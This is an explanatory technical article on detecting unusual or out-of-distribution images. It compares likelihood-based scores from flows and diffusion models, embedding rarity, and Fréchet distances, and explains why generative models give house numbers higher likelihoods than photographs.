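# Judging unusual inputs by embedding rarity and Fréchet distance instead of likelihood

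## What it means to call an input unusual

Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning concerned with recognising inputs unlike the data a model learned from. It grew partly out of anomaly detection. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) trace the history of anomaly detection to a 1969 paper that defined outliers as samples that "appear to deviate markedly from other members of the sample". They point out that this definition leaves much open. It does not specify the space in which to measure deviation, which distance to use, or how much deviation counts as "marked".

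An evaluator may need to judge whether a model's training data contained anything like a given photograph, or like a batch of a few thousand generated test images. She could look through a few hundred training pictures herself, but with hundreds of millions she needs a score that a program can compute. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) took test images related to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and looked up the nearest image to each in LAION, a very large public collection of captioned images from the web. For a test set of sketches, LAION clearly held closer matches than ImageNet's own training photographs did. How unusual an input is therefore depends on the collection it is compared with.

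### Four meanings of "unusual"

An image can be a rare but valid example of its kind, which is called semantic rarity. *Rarity Score* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from well-known image collections: people wearing various accessories among the face photographs, white animals among the animal portraits, and uncommon statues among the artworks. These images come from the same source as the rest of their collections, but there are few like them.

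An image can also be unusual because it is corrupted, even if its subject is the most common one in the collection. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) introduces BROAD, a benchmark that includes ImageNet photographs corrupted by defocus blur, noise, artificial snow or excess brightness, each at the highest of five severities.

An image can also be unusual because it comes from another domain, such as a cartoon of a dog among photographs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use the term covariate shift for changes that leave the correct label intact, including both cartoons and corruptions. They contrast it with semantic shift, where the class itself is new, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives an airplane. In both cases the input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes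 from a different source than the ordinary examples. A rare image may not be OOD, since Li and colleagues point out that an outlier can lie in a sparse part of the training distribution without any shift.

Finally, a familiar scene can have impossible content. *Breaking Common Sense* (Bitton-Guetta, Bitton and colleagues, 2023) describes the WHOOPS! dataset, for which thirty designers started with two things that plausibly occur together and replaced one of them. For example, they replaced a notebook in Albert Einstein's hand with a smartphone. Another image shows a candle burning inside a sealed bottle. The objects are normal individually but odd in combination. People usually notice the oddity. On 100 such images mixed with normal counterparts, the majority vote of three annotators was right 92% of the time, although all three agreed in only 70% of cases.

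A score may catch one of these four and miss another. Random noise changes nearly every pixel of a photograph but not its subject, while the smartphone in Einstein's hand changes only a small patch but makes the scene impossible. Impossible scenes seem to be hard for CLIP, the vision-language model behind many of the scores discussed here, though the evidence is indirect. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) used CLIP without further training to sort WHOOPS! images into "strange" and "normal", and it reached 60.78% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. SigLIP, a similar model, reached 81.57% on their own larger dataset after fine-tuning on labelled examples, close to the human accuracy of 82.22%. The evidence is indirect because it comes from classifiers, which have at least a description of the two classes. A rarity score has no such description, so it would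 be surprising if it did much better than CLIP's 60.78%.

### One input or a set of inputs

Judging the evaluator's single photograph also differs from judging her batch of generated images. If an image generator collapses and produces a thousand near-copies of one typical face, no single image is unusual, but the batch is very unlike a thousand real portraits. Conversely, one badly corrupted picture among ten thousand good ones may barely change a statistic of the whole set.

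Common measures of generated images, such as the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compare one set of images with another and don't score individual images. Han and colleagues wrote their paper because of this gap. Scores of single images can also be used to compare sets. Han and colleagues, for instance, ranked image generators by the mean rarity of the rarest 0.1% to 1% of their output. But such an average is a narrower measure than a comparison of two sets. It would give the collapsed generator a low rarity, which is correct for each face, but would not detect the repetition.

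### From pixels to embeddings

Likelihood is the oldest idea for scoring how unusual an input is. Some generative models assign a probability density to any image they are given. This density, called the input likelihood, is roughly how much probability the model concentrates around those exact pixel values. It covers all the values jointly, which for a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high means 150,528 numbers. Salehi and colleagues report that some of these models assign higher likelihoods to abnormal images than to ordinary ones, the opposite of what one would expect.

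The alternative is to compare embeddings instead of pixels. An encoder is a trained network that turns an input into a vector, usually of a few hundred numbers, and this vector is the input's embedding. Two embeddings are often compared by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It depends only on the vectors' directions, not their lengths, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

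CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder whose outputs lie in the same space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million images with their accompanying texts. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. Of the roughly one billion combinations, only 32,768 are true pairs. The training loss measures how well the similarities identify the correct text for each image among all the texts in the batch, and the correct image for each text. Lowering this loss raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of the rest.

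In the resulting space, two photographs tend to lie close together if similar captions would suit them, even when they share hardly any pixel values, as with snapshots of different dogs in different snowy places. Conversely, Salehi and colleagues note that samples may differ little in raw pixels but a lot in a learned representation.

An embedding is usual or unusual only relative to a reference set, the collection of ordinary examples against which the evaluator judges it. This set can be small, such as the 5,000 photographs from MS-COCO (a collection of captioned everyday scenes) that Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, embedded with CLIP, or as large as LAION. It can differ from the encoder's training data, though the two are easy to confuse. A photograph of a tractor may have thousands of similar images in CLIP's training data and none in a reference set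 of faces, in which case it will correctly be scored as unusual. An evaluator who wants to compare an input with CLIP's own training data must use a substitute, because OpenAI never released that dataset, as *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) records. Her result then strictly applies only to the substitute.

With these pieces in place, the three families of score are quickly described:

- An input likelihood is the density that a generative model assigns to the raw input, with low values counting as unusual.
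- Embedding rarity measures how sparsely the reference set occupies the region around an input's embedding.
- A Fréchet distance compares two sets of inputs through the means and covariances of their embeddings.

### What "density-free" means

Embedding rarity and the Fréchet distance don't require computing a likelihood of the raw input, but they still involve density. The simplest rarity score, the distance from an embedding to its nearest neighbours in the reference set, is in effect a density estimate. The closer the ten nearest neighbours are, the denser the reference set is around that embedding.

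Other scores rely on density more explicitly. Guille-Escuret and colleagues recommend modelling the density of a network's features as a proxy for the density of the image, arguing that the image has too many dimensions and too intricate a structure to model directly. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) fits an explicit density model to CLIP embeddings without assuming that they follow a Gaussian distribution.

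Ahnouch and Elaachak examined a popular score, the squared length of an embedding after whitening (a linear change of coordinates that gives the reference embeddings zero mean and identity covariance). Several earlier papers had interpreted this score as a log-likelihood. They found that it had a correlation of 0.80 with a density estimate that assumes no particular distribution, so it orders images sensibly. But the probabilities calculated for extreme values by assuming a Gaussian distribution were wrong by orders of magnitude. Even a perfect density of embeddings would not be a density of images, because an encoder discards information and can map very different pixel arrays to nearly the same point.

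### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers test a score by applying it to inputs whose source they know and counting its mistakes. Suppose a score rates ten images from 1, the most ordinary, to 10, the most unusual. Five are photographs from the same source as the reference set (in-distribution, or ID) and five are cartoons (out-of-distribution, or OOD).

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
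| Source | ID | ID | ID | ID | OOD | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD | OOD |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input scores as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. Five cartoons and five photographs make 25 pairs. The cartoon scores higher in 23 of them, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. In the other two pairs, the photograph that scored 7 beats the cartoons that scored 5 and 6. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the scores are meaningless as probabilities.

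FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only five photographs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold has to be 7. The cartoons at 5 and 6 also pass, and the FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) follows the convention that "positive" means in-distribution, so a false positive is a cartoon accepted as a photograph.

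The photograph at 7 caused all the error in this example. With a thousand photographs, the threshold would leave out the fifty highest-scoring ones, and a single stray would matter much less. But if the photograph at 7 shows one of Han's white animals, it is unusual and its high score is correct. Both figures still count it as an error because it comes from the reference source. AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a score separates two sources, so an evaluator looking for rare but valid images should not choose her score by them alone.

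The figures also depend heavily on which OOD inputs the test includes. Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from typical reference features, allowing for the spread in each direction. They used ImageNet as the reference and took features from all layers of an image classifier. The AUROC was 0.956 on corrupted images but 0.261 on photographs that show two familiar subjects at once, such as a dog next to a cat. The second score is far worse than chance. When a two-subject photograph was paired with a reference image, the detector rated the two-subject photograph as more ordinary about three times out of four. Features from the last layer alone gave 0.833 and 0.634, respectively.

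Sometimes the encoder loses the relevant difference before any score is computed. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance on its features to pick out dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The classifier could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without features that separate cats from dogs, and the two animals' embeddings largely overlapped.

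## Scoring an input by its likelihood

A generative model that works directly on pixels doesn't discard differences between images the way an encoder does. Low density under such a model was proposed as a warning sign at least as early as a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. Models of photographs became good enough to test the idea seriously only around 2018, when low density proved to be an unreliable warning sign.

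### How the models compute a likelihood

The density of an image is usually a tiny number, so researchers take its negative logarithm to base 2 and divide by the number of pixel values. The result is measured in bits per dimension, and a lower figure means a higher likelihood. A colour image 32 pixels wide and high has 3,072 values, so 3 bits per dimension corresponds to a density of 2^−9,216. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 brightness levels would give every image 8 bits per dimension.

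Autoregressive models, such as PixelCNN, predict pixel values one at a time. For each value, the network outputs a probability for every possible level, given the values before it. Summing the logs of the probabilities it gave to the levels that occurred gives the exact log-likelihood of the image.

A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a vector z of the same size. Training pushes the vectors towards a standard normal distribution, and the log-likelihood has two terms:

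log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|, where z = f(x).

The second term, the volume term, accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. The determinant of a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix generally takes a lot of computation, so designers choose layers that make it easy to compute. In the flow called Glow, half of the values pass through a layer unchanged and determine a scale and a shift for the other half. The log-determinant of that step is the sum of the log-scales, so flows also give exact likelihoods.

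Pixel values are whole numbers but a flow's density is continuous, so the usual remedy is to add random noise smaller than one brightness level. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) explains that the average log-density of the noisy copies is then a lower bound on the log-probability of the original pixels.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates an image from a random code. Computing the image's exact likelihood would require averaging over all possible codes, so a VAE computes a lower bound instead. Generative adversarial networks have no tractable likelihood at all.

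Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, either randomly or deterministically. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) explains that earlier work reported only lower bounds on the log-likelihood for the random process, while the deterministic process gives the exact value, apart from numerical error. The deterministic process is a continuous-time flow that carries each image along a smooth path to a noise vector. Adding up the expansion and contraction along this path gives the log-likelihood. Flow-matching models learn such a path directly, and the same computation applies.

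Karczewski and colleagues also found a way to estimate an image's likelihood while the random process generates it, with no extra computation. The estimate is too high on average. For 512 images generated by each of two models, its correlations with the deterministic value were 0.996 and 0.999, so the choice between the two hardly affects the ranking of generated images. The same may not hold for inputs that the models didn't generate.

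"Exact" in all these cases means exact for the trained model. The model's density can still differ from the density of the data it learned from.

### House numbers score as more ordinary than photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then computed likelihoods for SVHN, which contains house numbers cropped from Google Street View. The CIFAR-10 training images averaged 3.386 bits per dimension and unseen CIFAR-10 images 3.464, but the house numbers averaged only 2.389. Over 3,072 dimensions, that is about 3,300 fewer bits per image than the unseen photographs, which means Glow assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood.

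The histograms showed that the whole SVHN distribution had shifted, so the result was not due to a few outliers. PixelCNN and a VAE gave the same result. A Glow model trained on FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) gave 2.958 bits per dimension to unseen clothing and 1.833 to handwritten digits from MNIST. Models trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) and on ImageNet also gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to images from their own datasets. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models barely changed the results.

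However, the effect depends on which dataset the model is trained on. A model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than SVHN images, as one would hope. An evaluator who tested only this case would conclude that likelihood works very well.

### Diffusion models and flows in 2025 and 2026

Newer models still have this problem. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) shows that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 gives SVHN the higher likelihood, though likelihoods fitted to an encoder's representations separate the two better. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained a flow-matching model on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 0.105 for SVHN, far worse than chance. With faces as the OOD images, the AUROC was 0.496, about chance. A model trained on SVHN reached 0.980 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD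 images.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.026 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with ResFlow, a flow from 2019. But its FashionMNIST model detected MNIST digits with an AUROC of 0.880, although Glow had failed on that pair. So the failure depends on the model as well as on the two datasets.

Corrupted images show more clearly what the likelihood responds to. Bomatter and colleagues applied 19 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 test images. Raw likelihood had an AUROC of 1.00 on four kinds of added noise, but only 0.20 on Gaussian blur and 0.19 on reduced contrast, because blurred and low-contrast images usually had higher likelihoods than clean ones.

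Karczewski and colleagues found the same with diffusion models of faces. Blurring a test image always raised its likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. They also built a sampler that targets images of especially high density. Depending on the noise level at which they switched to it, it produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, even though the training data contained no cartoons. On CIFAR-10 they compared these images with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and no ordinary sample had a higher likelihood. *Devil is in the Details* (2025) uses this relationship to control how much detail an image contains by controlling its likelihood during generation.

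### Simple images need fewer bits

The blur results suggest an explanation based on compression. A good compressor uses about −log₂ p(x) bits for an image of probability p(x), so images with higher likelihood compress to smaller files. A plain sky is easy to predict from its neighbouring pixels, even for a model trained only on photographs of animals and vehicles.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) tested this on twelve datasets in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*. Under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, images of a single colour had the highest likelihoods, followed by three collections with large empty backgrounds. Random noise had the lowest. The correlation between compressed size and likelihood was below −0.9 for every lossless compressor they used. They remark that replacing the model's likelihood with the negative of the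 compressed size would give almost the same result.

In another experiment, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, up to a single block covering the whole image. The likelihood rose at each step. But averaging also pulls the values towards mid-grey, which weakens this evidence because Nalisnick and colleagues have a rival explanation based on low variance. SVHN has roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance, so they say it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, a second-order approximation predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the model's parameters. Making images greyer did raise their likelihood. But variance can't be the whole explanation, since black-and-white digits are far from mid-grey and still score very high under a CIFAR-10 model.

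Karczewski and colleagues report a correlation of 97% between likelihood estimates and the amount of information in an image, measured by the size of its PNG file. Their 1,344 face images included many with extreme blur, which widens the range of values and probably strengthens the correlation.

An identity that Kim and Yoon take from a paper by Anthony Caterini and Gabriel Loaiza-Ganem shows how compressibility can outweigh strangeness. The average cost of coding images from a source Q with a model is

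average cost = H(Q) + KL(Q‖model).

H(Q) is the entropy of the source, which is the average negative log-likelihood under a perfect model of Q. KL(Q‖model) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the amount added by using this model instead. Strange images have a large KL divergence, but if their entropy is low enough, their total can still be lower than that of ordinary images.

In Nalisnick and colleagues' experiments, a Glow model trained on SVHN used 2.057 bits per dimension to encode house numbers, while one trained on CIFAR-10 used 2.389. By a rough estimate, the mismatch between the CIFAR-10 model and the house numbers added at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image, which is strong evidence that the images are unusual for that model. But house numbers are also simpler than photographs, by about 1.4 bits per dimension if each model's result on its own test set stands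 in for the entropy. This difference outweighs the mismatch, so the house numbers still receive a higher likelihood than the photographs. The identity also explains why the reverse case is easy to detect. For a model trained on house numbers, photographs are both unfamiliar and more complex, so both terms increase the number of bits.

Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding Gaussian noise to the SVHN images only. The AUROC rose from near zero to almost 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above roughly 0.01. A little added randomness is therefore enough to reverse the ranking, but this method isn't a usable detector because it requires knowing which images are OOD.

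### The typical set

Another explanation comes from the geometry of high-dimensional distributions. In a standard normal distribution with 768 dimensions, the log-density at a point x is a constant minus half the squared norm of x, so the density peaks at the origin. A typical sample has a squared norm of about 768, which puts its log-density about 384 nats (units of natural logarithm) below the peak. The density at the origin is therefore about 10^167 times the density at a typical sample.

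Yet samples almost never fall near the origin. The probability that a sample lies at distance r from it depends on the density multiplied by the volume at that distance, and the volume grows as r to the power of 767. The product is greatest near r = 27.7, the square root of 768, and about 95% of samples have norms between 26.3 and 29.1, a thin shell called the typical set.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the same thing happens with images. In its example of a normal distribution centred on a uniformly grey picture, the grey picture has the highest density, but samples never resemble it. Similarly, a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number, although it gives house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) adds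 that this happens when an OOD input is close to the peak in low-variance directions that dominate the likelihood. Fine detail in photographs plausibly supplies many such directions. If so, a smooth image is near the centre in all of them, and the typical-set and compression explanations partly describe the same fact.

Not every flow places house numbers near the origin, though. When Nalisnick and colleagues split Glow's log-likelihood into its two terms, SVHN had slightly lower values than CIFAR-10 for log p(z), so its vectors were somewhat further from the origin. Its higher total came from the volume term. In the constant-volume version of Glow, only log p(z) can vary between images. SVHN is still more likely than CIFAR-10 under that model, so its vectors must lie closer to the origin.

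According to Bomatter and colleagues, Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath reject the typical-set explanation in a 2021 paper and blame errors in the model's density estimate instead. If no image could belong to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give every SVHN house number a density of zero, so any high likelihood for a house number would be the model's error.

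### Density depends on the coordinates

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that the problem would remain even with no estimation error, because density depends on how the input is represented.

Let x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, so that its density is 1 everywhere, and let y = x². Squaring is reversible on this interval, so y contains the same information as x. The density of y is 1/(2x), because squaring squeezes small values together and spreads large ones apart. This density is 5 at x = 0.1 and about 0.56 at x = 0.9, so two points that had equal density before squaring now differ by a factor of nine. Image files normally store brightness on a scale close to a power law, so this kind of transformation is common.

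Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, the verdict on an input shouldn't depend on a continuous, reversible change of coordinates. Density thresholds violate this principle. Their first proposition shows that, for any continuous score that stays above some fixed positive number, one can find new coordinates in which the true density equals the score at every point. The construction changes only the last coordinate, stretching it where the score is lower than the present density and compressing it where the score is higher. A change of coordinates can therefore make any chosen input look common or rare.

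Fixing the distribution in advance, for example by requiring the coordinates to follow a standard normal, does not solve the problem in two or more dimensions. The second proposition shows that for any ordinary point and any outlier, there is a transformation that exchanges their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged.

Typicality also depends on the choice of coordinates. A change of coordinates can turn the data into a uniform distribution on a cube, where every point has density 1 and so counts as typical. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives numerical examples in which a density-based search fails after this kind of transformation.

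Le Lan and Dinh also construct a case with ordinary pixels. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, spread over a cube in colour space with sides of 10 brightness levels. A few are white, confined to a cube with sides of one level. White pixels are about a thousand times rarer but occupy a thousandth of the volume, so black and white have equal density. A density threshold does not flag the conspicuous white pixels, but it does flag one particular dark grey.

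This argument rules out a guarantee that density will identify anomalies, but it doesn't show that density fails in any particular coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that practitioners rarely design their inputs to obscure anomalies, but they reply that cameras, image processing and downsampling all transform the data in ways nobody chose with anomaly detection in mind.

They answer the estimation-error account by questioning its assumption that the two sources never overlap. Adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either source gives every possible image a non-zero density, so a perfect model's density at a house number need not be zero. They don't prove that CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlap in a way that matters, and how high a perfect model's density at a house number would be remains unknown.

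Better models don't settle the dispute either. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) introduces TarFlow, which improved on the best previous likelihoods by a large margin. But these results measure how well the model fits images like its training data. How the model scores house numbers depends on KL(SVHN‖model), which training on photographs constrains only indirectly.

### Testing for typicality

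If a suspiciously high likelihood is also a warning sign, the obvious repair is to reject inputs at both ends. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues works as follows:

1. Compute the average negative log-likelihood of the training images, as an estimate of the model's entropy.
2. Compute the same average for the new batch, which can be a single image.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages.
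4. Repeatedly draw batches of the same size from held-out ordinary images and compute their differences, to find how large a difference is normal.

In the Glow figures above, the training average is 3.386 bits per dimension. An image at the SVHN average of 2.389 differs from it by 0.997, while an image at the average for unseen CIFAR-10 images differs by only 0.078.

On single images, Bomatter and colleagues found that the test raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.105 to 0.790. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) also reports gains on SVHN from a single-image test with a diffusion model's likelihood bound. But in Bomatter and colleagues' experiment, the AUROC fell from 0.496 to 0.421 when the OOD images were faces. The likelihoods of faces overlap with those of CIFAR-10 and are more concentrated, so the test rates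 faces as more typical than many CIFAR-10 photographs. The images it rated most unusual were CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds.

### Subtracting the compressed size

Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity directly. They compute the image's negative log-likelihood in bits per dimension, compress the image with a lossless format such as PNG or FLIF, express the compressed size in the same units, and subtract it:

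S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/D − L(x),

where D is the number of pixel values and L(x) the compressed size per value. The compressor serves as a general model of all images. If the trained model needs more bits than the compressor, S is positive and the image is probably foreign to the model. A plain image no longer benefits from being plain, because it is cheap for both.

With Glow and FLIF, the AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.950 for SVHN, from 0.024 to 1.000 for constant-colour images, and from 0.621 to 0.863 for faces. It rose less for CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs in other classes, from 0.582 to 0.736. These figures may be slightly too high, because the inputs were compared with the model's training images. Unseen CIFAR-10 images had an AUROC of 0.618, but it would have been 0.5 if the score did not distinguish them from the training images.

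The 2026 results are less favourable. Bomatter and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.782 on SVHN with PNG. On their SVHN-trained model, the correction lowered the AUROC for CIFAR-10 from 0.980 to 0.729, because it subtracted the complexity of the photographs, which had been a useful clue.

### Dividing by a background model

The correction of Serrà and colleagues is a special case of a likelihood ratio, which compares the trained model with a second model of images in general. In 2019, Jie Ren and colleagues proposed training that second model. As Serrà and colleagues describe it, the method trains one model on the ordinary images and a background model on randomly altered copies of them. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods. Both models should predict features such as an empty black border about equally well, so the contributions of these features cancel, and what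 remains should come from the content. The method has two settings to tune, and it works only if the two models capture the background equally well.

Ratios also avoid the objection about coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities at a point by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Le Lan and Dinh recommend ratios for this reason, but they stress that the background model amounts to an explicit guess about where anomalies come from, and that without some such guess no test can do better than chance against every possible source.

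When the guess is right, the gain can be large. If the evaluator knew that the foreign inputs were house numbers, she could use the SVHN-trained Glow as the background. On average, a house number takes 0.332 fewer bits per dimension to encode under that model than under the CIFAR-10 one, so the ratio would correctly mark it as foreign.

The table gives AUROCs for single images. Kim and Yoon got theirs with ResFlow. Bomatter and colleagues used flow matching and did not test a background ratio.

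| Trained on → OOD images | Model | Raw likelihood | Typicality | Complexity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | ResFlow | 0.026 | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | Flow matching | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | – |
| CelebA → SVHN | ResFlow | 0.016 | 0.949 | 0.800 | 0.446 |
| CelebA → SVHN | Flow matching | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | – |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | ResFlow | 0.635 | 0.363 | 0.625 | 0.702 |
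| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | Flow matching | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | – |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | ResFlow | 0.582 | 0.608 | 0.574 | 0.183 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | Flow matching | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | – |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | ResFlow | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.964 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | Flow matching | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | – |

Each repair helps on the famous pair but fails elsewhere. The complexity correction has the most puzzling results. For a model of faces tested on house numbers, it gave 0.800 with one flow and 0.077 with the other. The two experiments differ in several ways besides the model, and it isn't clear which difference matters. An evaluator who doesn't know what the unusual inputs will look like has no good basis for choosing one of these columns in advance.

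### Looking past the likelihood value

Bomatter and colleagues keep the flow but don't use its likelihood. Their method, SITN, maps an image back to its noise vector. For an ordinary image, the 3,072 numbers in that vector should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One statistic tests whether their histogram has the right shape, and another tests for repeating patterns among them. The final score is the more extreme of the two, relative to held-out ordinary images. This is stricter than checking the vector's norm, since a vector can have a typical norm and still contain a visible checkerboard.

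SITN scored 0.946 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.986 on CelebA against SVHN. On the corrupted images it averaged 0.85, compared with 0.59 for raw likelihood. It is still weak on CIFAR-10 against faces, where it scored 0.671. It also wrongly flags some ordinary photographs with large plain backgrounds, because the flow fails to turn those areas into proper noise. So far only the method's inventors have reported these figures, and only for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

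Kim and Yoon embed the new image with an encoder trained on ImageNet and find its highest cosine similarity to any reference image. They then add noise to the image, using more noise when the similarity is lower, and compute the flow's likelihood of the result. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, this gives an AUROC of 0.992. But the AUROC was 0.994 when they gave the flow only noise of the chosen strength, without the image, and 0.995 when they used the similarity alone, without the flow. The similarity did at least as well as the full method on nine of their ten pairs. The likelihood did help when they replaced the real similarities with artificial, much weaker ones, raising the AUROC from about 0.76 to about 0.81. In that test, the flow had trained on SVHN, where raw likelihood already works.

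## Choosing the encoder and the reference set

Kim and Yoon's experimental results depended almost entirely on the similarity between embeddings, which came from one encoder trained on ImageNet. Another encoder would have produced different similarities, so an evaluator has to choose an encoder before choosing a formula.

A score of a single embedding has the form s(f(x)), where f is the encoder and s is the formula, so two images with the same embedding get the same score under every formula. Images with nearly the same embedding get similar nearest-neighbour scores, because if two embeddings are a distance d apart, their distances to the nearest reference image differ by at most d. Suppose that replacing the notebook in Einstein's hand with a smartphone barely moves the embedding. Both pictures will then get about the same nearest-neighbour score, however the evaluator tunes it.

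For sets of images, too, the encoder seems to matter more than the formula. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) compared the output of 41 image generators with real images, using nine encoders and several distances. The Fréchet distance, a version corrected for sample size, and a kernel-based alternative all ranked the generators in essentially the same order, but changing the encoder could change the order substantially.

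### Inception, CLIP and DINOv2

The last column of this table lists the parts of an image that most affected the Fréchet distance when Stein and colleagues computed it with each encoder.

| Encoder | Training task | Numbers per embedding | Most influential parts of an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | Sorting ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes | 2,048 | Whatever object matches the predicted class |
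| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Matching images with their captions | 768 | A few main objects, or the eyes and lips of a face |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Giving consistent outputs for different views of an image | 1,024 | The overall structure, including the main objects |

DINOv2 is self-supervised, meaning it learns from images without class labels or captions. "ViT-L/14" means a large vision transformer that divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. CLIP also comes in a smaller version, ViT-B/32, with 512 numbers per embedding. The CLIP model in this comparison was an open reimplementation trained on a different dataset, so the results may not carry over exactly to OpenAI's original.

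A longer embedding doesn't necessarily describe an image more fully. Inception has the longest embedding of the three, but for photographs of bedrooms its Fréchet distance responded mainly to a single object in the room. ConvNeXt, a newer classifier trained on a larger version of ImageNet with more classes, behaved similarly, so the narrow focus seems to come from learning to classify.

Stein and colleagues also tested MAE and data2vec, which learn by predicting hidden parts of an image. Both responded to textures and shapes across the whole picture, and often less to the main object. That might help an evaluator find corrupted files, but would be a drawback for finding unusual subjects.

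### Inception and the ImageNet classes

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, explain why Inception works poorly on images unlike ImageNet's. FID uses the network's features from just before its final classification step. A single linear layer turns these features into class scores, so they contain almost the same information as the classes. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so the features are poorly suited to images of them.

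Kynkäänniemi and colleagues added one generated face at a time to 49,999 others and measured how strongly the FID depended on each region of the new image. The most influential regions were usually outside the face, on the object matching Inception's top predicted class, such as a seat belt or a bow tie. With pictures of cats, which do have ImageNet classes, the influential regions were mostly on the animal, although some background objects also mattered.

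The same researchers then lowered the FID without changing the generator:

1. They generated 250,000 faces and gave each one a weight.
2. They adjusted the weights to make the FID between the weighted faces and real portraits as small as possible.
3. They drew 50,000 faces, using the weights as probabilities.

The FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 (66%), which would normally count as a breakthrough. But the selected faces did not look clearly better, and realistic and visibly flawed images were about equally common among the highest and the lowest weights. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also measured the same selection with other encoders. The Fréchet distance fell by 37% with ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, but by only 12.7% with SwAV, which was trained without ImageNet's labels, and by 4.3% with CLIP.

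This experiment doesn't prove that CLIP is harder to fool. The weights were chosen to lower Inception's distance, so we would expect a smaller effect on any other encoder, and weights chosen for CLIP might lower its distance just as much. But the weights weren't chosen for ResNet-50 either, and its distance fell far more than CLIP's, which suggests that Inception and ResNet-50 share a weakness that comes from ImageNet classification.

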